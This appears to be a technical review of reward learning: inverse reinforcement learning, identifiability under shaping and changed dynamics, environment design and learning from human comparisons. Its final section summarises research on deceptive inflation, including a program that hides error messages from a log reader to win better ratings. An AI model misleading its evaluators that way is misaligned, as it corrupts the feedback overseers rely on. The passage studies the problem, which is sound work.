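|---|---|---|
| Box reaches the goal | 1 | 0.5 |
| Box falls into the ditch | −1 | 1 |
| Value of pushing at odds of 80 to 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value of pushing at odds of 50 to 50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Best action at odds of 50 to 50 | Safe action | Push |

The two rewards differ only by S′-redistribution, so demonstrations in the simulator are consistent with both. Suppose a real robot has a worse grip, and half its pushes end in the ditch. The robot takes the safe option under reward A but pushes under reward B, because B encodes a preference for the box ending up in the ditch.

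Skalse and colleagues proved that this kind of error has no upper limit. Suppose a new environment has different dynamics from the training environment, and we assign an arbitrary number to each state-action pair whose outcome probabilities differ between the two. By their Theorem 4.2, whatever the true reward is, some reward fits the training data perfectly and has exactly those numbers as its expected values for those pairs in the new environment.

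The proof solves two equations for each action. In the example, with x for the goal, y for the ditch and L for the chosen number, they are

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.6 and 0.5x + 0.5y = L,

which give x = 1 − 2L/3 and y = 8L/3 − 1. Setting L to 0 gives reward A, and setting it to 0.75 gives reward B. Setting it to 100 gives about −66 for the goal and 266 for the ditch, and that reward fits every demonstration in the simulator too. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The theorem covers optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators alike, since the policies of all three follow from their Q-values.

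Limiting the size of the reward makes a small mismatch between simulator and robot much less dangerous, at least when a single step decides the outcome. If no outcome can be worth more than 1 or less than −1, rewards A and B are the two extremes, and the value of pushing at 50 to 50 odds lies between 0 and 0.75. If the odds shift only to 79 to 21, the value stays between 0.58 and 0.605, and the robot pushes regardless of which reward is correct.

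The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, because redistribution is impossible without them. But making the reward depend only on the current state and action assumes that the person values pushing the box regardless of what happens to it. Skalse and colleagues note that extra states can represent the outcomes, though the observer may have no data about those states.

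Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that tying rewards to actions also makes potential shaping harmful. In the corridor from S through M to the goal, the shaped reward was 4.5 for moving from S to M, −4 for reaching the goal and −5 for stepping back. Suppose the learned reward gives 4.5 for the action of stepping forward at S, wherever the agent ends up. If the floor becomes slippery and half of those steps fail, the agent still receives 4.5 for each attempt. Walking back and forth from M then has a return of about 9, compared with −4 for going to the goal, so the agent never reaches the goal. With the original reward, it still goes straight to the goal.

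### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues avoid both problems by letting the reward depend on the state alone. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy. The other, the discriminator, tries to tell the expert's steps from the policy's, and it computes the probability that a step came from the expert as

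D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a|s)],

where π(a|s) is the policy's own probability of the action and f is a learned function. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so it maximises f plus a bonus for unpredictability. The two networks take turns until the discriminator can do no better than guess.

At that point an unrestricted f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. This is a version of the reward for copying the expert, and it is nearly useless in any other environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

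f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the shaping and leave g as the reward to carry over. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the best g equals the true reward plus a constant.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment, training a new policy on it in another, and scoring that policy with the true reward. In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, a reward that depended only on the state led to optimal behaviour under new dynamics. A reward that could also depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random. In a maze where the way round a wall was on the left in training and on the right in the test, only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal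 consistently. The other learned rewards led the agent along the old path, which was now blocked.

For the hardest test, they trained on a four-legged ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on the learned state-only reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled with the hind legs, a gait that appears nowhere in the demonstrations. It scored 130 on average over five runs, while copying the original policy scored −59 and an older inverse method scored about −44. Training on the true reward scored 316, so the policy trained on the learned reward reached about 40% of that score. The learned reward captured the direction of travel, but the shortfall could come from either the reward or the training on it.

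The restriction also lowers performance in the original environment. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running body, AIRL scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not. Some rewards depend on actions. The standard ant reward, for instance, penalizes torque, which the state alone does not determine.

Fu and colleagues also require the dynamics to connect every state to every other through a chain of links, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Cao and colleagues showed that, on one reading, this condition is not enough, because an environment with a single action can satisfy it even though the agent's behaviour gives no information about the reward. For random dynamics, they also require each state to have at least as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states.

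The push example violates this requirement because it has three possible next states (the goal, the ditch and the place where the safe action leads) but only two actions. Even an observer who knows that the person cares only about where the box ends up learns just a single average of the rewards for the goal and the ditch. A second, gentler push with different odds would supply the equation needed to separate the two. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-examines which environments allow the method to recover a transferable reward and how the choice of policy-training algorithm affects the result.

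### Two environments or two discount factors

An observer can watch behaviour in a second setting instead of restricting the reward. Cao and colleagues proved (Theorem 2) that observing two maximum-causal-entropy experts with the same reward is usually enough to determine that reward up to a constant, if the experts have different discount factors or face different enough dynamics.

The proof builds on the formula that gives the reward once the observer has chosen a value v(s) for each state. The second expert gives another expression for the same reward, with its own unknown values ṽ(s). Setting the two equal eliminates the reward:

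λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) = λ log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) ṽ(s′).

With n states and k actions, this is a system of n × k linear equations in 2n unknowns. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w and w̃ that satisfy

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′) for every s and a.

Cao and colleagues call the two settings "value-distinguishing" if this can hold only when w or w̃ is constant. Any shaping of the reward, other than adding a constant, then changes the behaviour in at least one setting. The equations therefore fix v up to a constant, and the formula then fixes the reward up to a constant.

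The corridor fails the condition if only the discount factor changes. At discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, an agent that receives −3.4 for moving from S to M, 3 for reaching the goal and 3.44 for stepping back behaves exactly like one with the original rewards of 0, 1 and 0. An observer who watches at both discount factors therefore cannot tell which rewards the agent has. At 0.99, the agent with the new rewards never finishes, because walking back and forth from M returns about 3.7 and finishing returns 3. The ambiguity arises because the agent has only one action at S, which leaves three equations for four unknowns. If the agent could also wait at S, its behaviour at the two discount factors would determine every reward.

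### When the equations are nearly degenerate

Satisfying the condition is no guarantee that the answer is usable. In the push example, let p be the probability of reaching the goal and q the value of pushing, which the observer infers from how often the person pushes. Then q = y + p(x − y), and two settings give

x − y = (q₁ − q₂)/(p₁ − p₂).

Under reward A, the true difference between goal and ditch is 2. Suppose the observer's two estimates of q are each off by 0.01, in opposite directions. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, the inferred difference is off by about 0.07. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.79, it is off by 2, so the goal and the ditch may look equally good. Both pairs of settings determine the reward in theory, but Cao and colleagues remark that in practice the linear system must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies and dynamics do not grow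 into large errors in the solution.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, in which the expert earns 1 for being in state 1. In the first environment, the expert's actions have no effect. In the second, one action in one state changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. For any β above zero, the two environments meet the condition for identifying the reward. Yet the exact negative of the true reward explains the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and with only a small error, proportional to β, in the second. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, an agent with the reversed reward leaves at every opportunity.

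A measure of how different two environments are can replace the yes-or-no condition. Each environment has a subspace of reward changes that its expert's behaviour cannot reveal. The angles between the two subspaces show how close a reward change can come to being undetectable in both environments. If the angles are large enough, a reward that nearly explains both experts' behaviour transfers to any dynamics with a bounded loss. With demonstrations from only one environment, the guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics.

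### A test that a computer can run

The value-distinguishing condition is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix. The matrix has one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each of the n states. Each row holds the coefficients of the unknown values in one of the equations above. Two experts determine the reward up to an added constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1.

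In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. It was also high enough on a grid of 100 squares where moves went astray at a rate of 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other, and on the same grid when only the discount factor differed. When the dynamics are estimated, the rank is very sensitive to small errors, so Rolland and colleagues also require the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed a threshold that grows with the estimation error. This singular value measures how strongly the equations constrain the least certain combination of values.

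Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts can identify the reward when part of the state changes by itself, as the wind does on a grid where it blows the agent one square off course. A person may enjoy windy days or hate them, but if nothing they do affects the wind, they behave the same either way. The ambiguity is therefore harmless unless the reward is used for an agent that can change the wind's effects, such as a robot that can put up a windbreak.

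A robot may not need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for whether every reward that fits the observed experts leads to optimal behaviour in a particular new environment. On the windy grid, four experts with different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for any other pattern, although they did not determine the reward. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but two experts were still enough to predict behaviour under a third level of volatility. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the two experts determined it exactly.

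The push example shows how this can happen. Suppose the person may also dislike the act of pushing, by an amount c, so that the value of a push is px + (1 − p)y − c. An observer who watches at two success rates cannot separate x, y and c. But the value is linear in p, so these two observations determine it at every other success rate. The missing information matters only if the robot later has some other way of moving the box.

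### Choosing which environments to show

When some environments reveal more about the reward than others, the learner can choose the more informative ones. Amin and Singh studied this approach in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). As Cao and colleagues summarise the result, observing an expert in suitably chosen environments identifies a state-only reward up to scale and a constant. The scale remains unknown because this expert makes no mistakes, whose frequency could otherwise reveal it. In Amin and Singh's 2017 follow-up with Jiang, the learner can set any task and sees the expert's whole policy each time. A person demonstrating tasks on a robot arm would find it hard to provide that much information.

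Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with a handful of demonstrations instead. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards and picks the environment

max over T of min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V(R, T, π)],

where V* is the best return obtainable under reward R in environment T, V is the return of policy π, and E averages over the rewards that are still possible. The inner part finds the policy that loses least on average, given the uncertainty. The outer part picks the environment where even that policy loses most. After the expert has demonstrated the task there, the learner updates its distribution and chooses again.

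Suppose the learner in the push example gives rewards A and B equal odds. At a success rate of 0.8, both rewards favour pushing and the expected loss is zero, so another demonstration there would not help. At 0.5, pushing is still the best choice, but it loses 0.3 if A is right, or 0.15 on average. The expected loss is largest, at 0.35, when every push ends in the ditch. Watching whether the person still pushes in that setting is the quickest way to find out whether they mind the ditch, even though the setting would look absurd to a robot designer. The rule also avoids impossible tasks, because the expected loss is zero when no policy can succeed.

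Kleine Buening and colleagues tried the method on a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the learner could place obstacles. After three mazes with two demonstrations each, the learner located all three goals and the lava. After three rounds in one fixed maze, it found only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to visit the others. It also missed goals when obstacles were placed randomly, and some of those mazes were unsolvable.

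For continuous control they built 20 variants of each task for demonstrations and 10 others for testing. In the maze task the variants differed in their walls, and in the MuJoCo tasks they differed in gravity and the proportions of the body. Every method received 50 expert trajectories. The scores below are for the test variants, where 100 is expert performance and 0 is acting at random:

| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
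|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, chosen variants | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, random variants | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using varied environments helped in all three MuJoCo tasks, even when the variants were random. Choosing the variants carefully helped less consistently. It made a clear difference in the maze, and perhaps in Swimmer, where the standard errors are large, but none in the other two tasks. Plain copying beat every learned reward in Swimmer, so a reward is not always the best thing to transfer. In the maze, more demonstrations in one environment did not significantly improve AIRL, while the version with carefully chosen variants levelled off at around 65 after 25 demonstrations. The method takes a lot of compute, since the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number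 of rounds.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, with guarantees. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that there is a fixed list of available dynamics. The learner first observes the expert in every setting on the list, because it cannot yet tell which ones are informative. It then estimates how much small changes in the weights would alter the expert's behaviour in each setting, and takes the next demonstration where behaviour is most sensitive to the combinations of weights that are still uncertain. A combination that does not affect behaviour in any available setting stays unknown, however many demonstrations the learner sees.

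Villin and colleagues proved that after n rounds the worst loss across the listed settings shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that does not depend on the number of settings. For dynamics outside the list, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations are added. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The proofs require a long opening cycle, but much shorter ones worked in practice. The proofs also assume that the learner knows how random the expert is, and getting this wrong adds an error in proportion to how far the expert is from optimal.

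### The same person in different settings

All of this assumes that the same reward drives the behaviour in every setting. Changing the setting is often easy. Villin and colleagues observe that a robotics laboratory can easily vary the position, mass or friction of an object, and a driving simulator can vary the road conditions, whereas every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In the coffee example, blocking P1 with a box is enough for the person's choices to reveal whether the laptop matters. Rolland and colleagues add that one person whose surroundings change over time can replace several experts, provided the person adapts.

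People may not adapt to a new environment at first. Someone who picks up a slippery cup for the first time will carry it like any other cup, and the inferred reward will reflect that old habit. Since even small errors in the assumed dynamics can badly distort an inferred reward, it would be sensible to let the person practise in each new environment before recording their behaviour.

Discount factors are harder to vary than friction because an experimenter can't set how much a person cares about the future. Comparing people with different degrees of patience doesn't solve this, since they may well want different things. One workaround is to end the session at random. If each step has a 10% chance of being the last, future rewards count for 10% less per step, which has the same effect as a lower discount factor. This works only if the person believes the stated chance and plans accordingly.

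A new setting can also change what the person attends to. The distracted coffee carrier may start to notice the laptop once it stands in the way. That would help an observer who wants to know what the person cares about on reflection, but it would violate the equations' assumption that only the dynamics have changed. The observer can partly test this assumption. When there are more equations than unknowns, usually no single reward will satisfy them for two policies that come from different rewards, and Theorem 2 allows for this outcome. If no single reward fits both settings, even allowing for noise, then the observer's assumptions about the person's reward or the behaviour model are wrong.

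Outside the laboratory, the settings may hardly vary. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it much. Gillingham and colleagues therefore inferred drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate lower taxes. Because the data vary so little, the predictions depend heavily on the structure of the economic model.

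Recent work in simulated control varies more than one thing at a time. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) learns from a single expert trajectory on most of its nine MuJoCo and robotics tasks, and includes a test of transfer to new dynamics. *ConTraIRL* (2026) varies both the dynamics and the goal for the ant, the half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and a swimmer, then tests the learned reward on combinations absent from the demonstrations. This is harder than the transfer tests by Fu and colleagues, because a change in the expert's movements may reflect new dynamics or a new goal, and the method has to distinguish the two.

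Such tests are cleaner with simulated experts than with people. Fu and colleagues, for example, generated their demonstrations by training a policy on the true reward, so the expert was optimised for that reward and performed well on it. A test with people would need the same operator to demonstrate a task under several levels of friction or load, then judge the robot's behaviour in a further setting withheld from the learner.

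## What comparisons between behaviours reveal

A person who cannot operate a robot arm can often still tell which of two attempts went better. Researchers can therefore use comparisons to infer rewards for tasks that nobody can demonstrate, and to ask about outcomes that a competent demonstrator would avoid. In the push example, rewards A and B fit the same demonstrations, but a person with reward A prefers a clip of the box reaching the goal to a clip of it in the ditch, while a person with reward B prefers the ditch clip. Unless the person answers by mistake, one comparison distinguishes A from B, just as a second environment would.

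### From choices to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this idea to simulated robots and Atari games. The method is a loop:

1. The current policy acts in the simulator.
2. The program cuts two short clips from the resulting runs and shows them to a person.
3. The person picks the better clip or calls them equal. The program records a label μ, which is 1 if the person chose clip A, 0 for clip B and 0.5 for a tie.
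4. The program fits a reward to all the labels so far, usually with a neural network.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the fitted reward, and the loop starts again.

The fit in step 4 minimises

loss = −Σ [μ log P(A over B) + (1 − μ) log P(B over A)],

where P is the Bradley-Terry rule applied to the summed rewards of the two clips. If the person chose A, each adjustment widens the gap R(A) − R(B) in proportion to 1 − P(A over B), so a surprising answer changes the reward more than an expected one. In the coffee example, choosing P1 over P2 raises only the weight on the laptop, because the cup stays upright in both. Choosing P1 over P3 raises only the weight on an upright cup. What the program learns thus depends on which pairs it shows, and Christiano's team picked pairs on which several fitted rewards disagreed.

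The loop has to repeat because the policy keeps changing. A reward fitted to clips of a robot lying on the floor provides little information about running, so the program needs labels on the newer behaviour too. Continued labelling also stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the fitted reward.

To measure how well this worked, the team replaced the person with a program that answered according to the benchmark's own reward, and hid that reward from the agent. On the eight MuJoCo tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, agents trained with 700 labels from this program performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels they did slightly better, which VITALab's *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024) attributes to the learned reward being better shaped. A learned reward can rank behaviour correctly and also be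 easier to learn from than the true reward, as in the corridor example with a well-chosen potential.

In the best-known result, the team taught a simulated one-legged hopper to do a backflip. The task had no benchmark reward to match, and it was unclear how to write one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the training took 900 bits of feedback, or about 900 answers, and less than an hour of the evaluator's time. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

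### Language models and crowds as judges

In recent work, a language model often makes the comparisons. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to walk at a commanded speed on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. GPT-5-mini read evenly spaced states from each of two runs and judged separately in which run the robot kept closer to the commanded velocity, was more stable and moved more smoothly. A network with one output per criterion learned from these rankings, and a weighted sum of the outputs gave a score σ(s) for each state.

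The model ranked runs better when asked about each criterion separately. Chen and colleagues compared its rankings of 100 pairs of runs with those of a hand-written expert reward. The rankings agreed 63% of the time when one prompt asked for an overall verdict. With a separate prompt for each criterion and a majority vote over repeated answers, agreement was 88% for velocity, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. Policies trained using 500 pairs of runs at least matched the expert reward's velocity tracking on all four terrains and beat it on some.

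The policy did not train on σ directly but on its change from one step to the next, and removing this difference made the results much worse. It looks like a different objective, but a line of algebra shows that it is not:

σ(s′) − σ(s) = (1 − γ)σ(s′) + [γσ(s′) − σ(s)].

The bracketed term is potential shaping with σ as the potential, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal in a run that never ends. The policy is still maximising the score the network learned, multiplied by 1 − γ.

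Chen and colleagues overstate the method slightly when they present it as eliminating task-specific reward engineering. They set the weights between criteria by hand, and gave smoothness 0.1 on flat ground and hills but 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. The prompts also contain a good deal of knowledge about walking, such as the instruction to penalise stumbles, but they omit joint torques and joint limits, both of which the expert reward penalises. The head-to-head comparison measured only velocity and posture, so it could have missed a gait that strained the joints.

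Another difficulty is that human judges disagree. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used labels from 100 crowd workers on standard recordings of a half-cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker. Its reward model has four components, which a small network weights separately for each clip. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, policies trained on its rewards averaged 84.3 over six locomotion data sets, compared with 77.4 for a similar model with one component and 60.7 for a model that scores each step in isolation. On one data set, a mixture of medium and expert walking, the policy scored 108.4, higher than a policy trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. Yuan and colleagues report no such result for the other five data sets.

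The advantage over the one-component model was negligible with labels from ten workers and grew with the number of workers, which suggests that the extra components capture differences in what people look for. But the weighting depends only on the clip, not on who is judging it. If half the workers prefer A and half prefer B, the model can at best predict 50%, as it would if everyone were indifferent. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate such people by grouping users with similar tastes and learning one reward per group. Users label single clips "good" or "bad", and the designer chooses the number of groups.

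### What unlimited comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues work out what would remain unknown about the reward after an unlimited number of answers. A "noisy" judge follows the Bradley-Terry rule with a known β, and a "noiseless" judge always picks the clip with the higher return.

| Theorem | Unlimited answers about | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Noisy choices between clips of any length, starting anywhere | Rewards for impossible steps |
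| 3.9 | Noisy choices between complete runs | Rewards for unreachable steps, and shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| 3.10 | Noiseless choices between clips | Scale and impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of rewards and leaves zero at zero |
| 3.11 | Noiseless choices between complete runs | Scale and everything listed for Theorem 3.9, possibly more |
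| 3.12 | Noiseless choices between gambles over complete runs | Scale and everything listed for Theorem 3.9, nothing more |

Theorem 3.8 implies that comparisons can reveal even the shaping that no demonstration can. This is possible because the permitted comparisons include one between a single step and an empty clip, whose return is zero. In the corridor, the step from M to the goal earns 1 under the original reward and −4 under the shaped one. With β = 1, a judge prefers that step to the empty clip 73% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. Comparing complete runs from S would not reveal this difference, because shaping lowers all their returns equally.

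Judges, like demonstrators, can reveal more when they make mistakes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. Losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If winning is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe. A judge who never makes mistakes prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so no number of answers can show whether the agent should gamble.

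A noisy judge's error rate reveals how much winning is worth. With β = 0.1, the judge prefers winning to the safe outcome 75% of the time if winning is worth 11 and 71% if it is worth 9. Telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about 2,000 answers to the same question. A more careful judge makes the two values harder to tell apart, because with β = 1 the judge errs only about once in 60,000 answers in the first case and once in 8,000 in the second. A more practical method, from Theorem 3.12, is to ask whether the person would rather have the safe outcome or an even chance of winning and losing. Even a noiseless answer to that question shows which action is better.

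The example depends on actions having random outcomes. When each action has only one possible outcome and the judge ranks complete runs, knowing which run is best is enough to act well. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, which may have helped the synthetic labels in the 2017 experiments work as well as they did.

Skalse and colleagues stress that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose a judge presses the wrong button 20% of the time, however large the difference between the clips. In the gamble example, that judge chooses winning over safety, safety over losing, and winning over losing, each 80% of the time. These rates are the same whether winning is worth 1 or 1,000. A program that fits the Bradley-Terry rule to equal numbers of each comparison places the safe outcome halfway between the other two. It then values the gamble and the safe action equally, whichever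 the judge prefers, and no amount of data corrects this.

Cleaning the data can cause the same trouble. A majority vote over repeated answers, as in MAPL, gives a more reliable order but discards the frequency of errors, which is the only evidence in the data of how large a difference is. Fitting a smooth function of a few features can partly make up for this, because features that vary gradually across many pairs constrain each other. The sizes of the differences then come from the assumed form of the reward rather than from the answers.

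### What people compare

All of this assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that they do not. Their simplest example is a maze with a reward of −1 per step, where one clip shows two steps towards the exit and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the Bradley-Terry rule predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

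Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how much return the clip's decisions gave up. With V*(s) as the best return obtainable from state s and Q*(s, a) as the best return after taking action a there,

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

and the judge chooses by the usual exponential rule, applied to minus the regret. The two steps towards the exit have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With β = 1, the judge picks the clip that makes progress 98% of the time.

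They also prove that the summed-reward model can fail to determine even the best policy, in three settings.

**Noiseless answers.** Comparisons can fail to identify the best behaviour even in a task that, unlike the gamble, involves no chance. Suppose an agent can exit at once for a penalty of 2, or take a two-step route with an equal penalty on each step. If each step's penalty is 0.5, the agent should take the route, for a total penalty of 1. If it is 1.5, the total is 3 and the agent should exit at once. When each clip shows one step, a noiseless judge gives the same answers in both cases, ranking each step of the route above the exit and the two steps as equal.

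Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change, with or without noise. But in tasks like the maze, where runs can end at different times, such a constant can change the best policy. Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward model performed catastrophically in grid worlds of this kind unless they added a workaround. They suspect this is one reason researchers so often give every run a fixed length.

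Comparisons between single-step clips cannot reveal the discount factor γ, because it does not affect a one-step sum of rewards. It can still change what the agent should do. An agent that can collect a reward of 1 now or 1.5 a step later should wait if γ is 0.9 but not if γ is 0.5.

These proofs do not contradict Theorem 3.8. Skalse and colleagues take the discount factor as given and assume noise. They also let the judge compare clips of different lengths, including empty ones, so a constant added to the reward no longer cancels. It is unclear whether a person can sensibly compare a two-second clip with an empty one.

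Knox and colleagues prove that when preferences between clips are based on regret, unlimited comparisons always determine the set of optimal policies, with or without noise in the answers. A clip has zero regret exactly when every decision in it is optimal, so the top-ranked clips together show every optimal action.

Knox and colleagues tested whether regret or summed reward better describes people's preferences by training workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in a grid world where a van makes a delivery. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and the road surface, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per step. Each worker then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained. On held-out answers, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward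 and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the person's actual answer a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so regret predicts better than summed reward, but neither predicts a single answer well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start.

The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With 18 to 90 answers, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than those fitted with the other model. With 180 or more answers, rewards fitted with either model always led to near-optimal policies.

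There are several reasons for caution, some of which Knox and colleagues state. Their model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely where they have little expertise. Hardly anyone judging a hopper's backflip, for example, knows the best torques. The model also assumes that people prefer a good decision that turned out badly to a bad one that turned out well. The researchers suspect that people can prefer either, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question. The workers knew the reward in dollars before they judged anything, so the experiment shows how people apply a reward they have learned, in one grid world. A user who is still working out what they want may answer differently.

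Regret also carries less information about the reward than Theorem 3.8 would suggest. Potential shaping leaves the regret of every clip unchanged, so the ambiguity that demonstrations leave comes back. If people do judge by regret and the program assumes summed rewards, the two errors partly cancel. In a task without chance or discounting, minus the regret of a step is

r + V*(s′) − V*(s),

which is the true reward shaped with the best possible potential. Apart from an added constant, the program learns a reward that works very well in the environment where people made their judgements. But V* belongs to that environment. If a wall moves, the learned reward still favours the old route, much like the unrestricted rewards in the maze that Fu and colleagues tested.

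### Several objectives at once

Sometimes a person cannot choose because each clip is better in a different way. Under H2, which values an upright cup and distance from the laptop equally, P2 and P3 both return 2. A Bradley-Terry model treats the paths as equally good and gives each an even chance of being preferred, but the person may be weighing a spill against a damaged laptop. Many studies drop such cases, and Knox and colleagues excluded every "can't tell" answer.

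Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat the inability to choose as evidence. Their judge can answer that the first clip is better, that the second is, that the two are equal, or that they are incomparable. If δ lists the differences between the clips on each of d objectives, the four answers have probabilities proportional to the exponentials of

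½ Σδ, −½ Σδ, α, and γ_c √d · std(δ) + β_c.

The standard deviation is large when the clips differ in opposite directions on different objectives. The constants α and β_c set how readily the person says "equal" or "incomparable", and γ_c sets how sensitive the person is to conflict.

If rewards are linear in known features, unlimited answers about sufficiently varied pairs of behaviours determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the program can also recover each one, except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers, related by rotations and reflections that leave the sum unchanged.

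Suppose one clip scores 2 higher than another on speed and 1 lower on each of safety and quietness. The differences (2, −1, −1) sum to 0 and their squares sum to 6. The same is true of the differences (√3, −√3, 0), so the formula gives the four answers the same probabilities in both cases. The program therefore cannot determine from the answers whether speed comes at the expense of both other objectives or of safety alone. Drago and colleagues prove that a robot that maximises the sum still finds the best policy despite this ambiguity. The ambiguity does matter if a user later asks the same robot to put more weight on safety, because the program has no separate safety objective to weight more heavily.

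Asking about each criterion by name, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids the rotation but doesn't show how the criteria trade off, such as how much speed the designer would give up for smoothness. The relative sizes of the learned scores are an unreliable guide to this, because under the Bradley-Terry rule they reflect how consistently the judge answers. A language model that ranks smoothness almost perfectly and stability less well will tend to produce a steeper score for smoothness, whatever the designer cares about. The hand-set weights in MAPL therefore have to correct for this difference as well as express priorities. It would be sensible to learn each criterion from its own questions and then fit the few weights to choices between whole behaviours, which do reflect the trade-off.

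### Judges who see part of the scene

A judge can only compare what the clips show. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a judge who sees an incomplete record of each run, forms a belief about what happened, and applies the Bradley-Terry rule to the return expected under that belief. A program designed as if the judge saw everything then learns how good a run looks, which can differ from how good it is.

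Their main result is that when this leads to the wrong policy, that policy shows at least one of two behaviours, which they call deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better because it makes the judge overestimate its return by more than the best policy does. In overjustification, the policy gives up true return to stop the judge underestimating it. To prove this, they note that a run's apparent return minus its true return equals the overestimate minus the underestimate. The learned policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference must be larger on average for the learned policy, which requires a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate.

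Lang and colleagues describe a program that installs software while a person reads the log and rates the result. If the person rarely suspects that error messages are missing, the program gets the best ratings by hiding them. If success normally leaves no message and the person takes silence for failure, the program gets better ratings by printing long logs that the person would rather not read. Control tasks have the same weakness, and Lang and colleagues cite a case in which evaluators misread the movement of a simulated robot hand.

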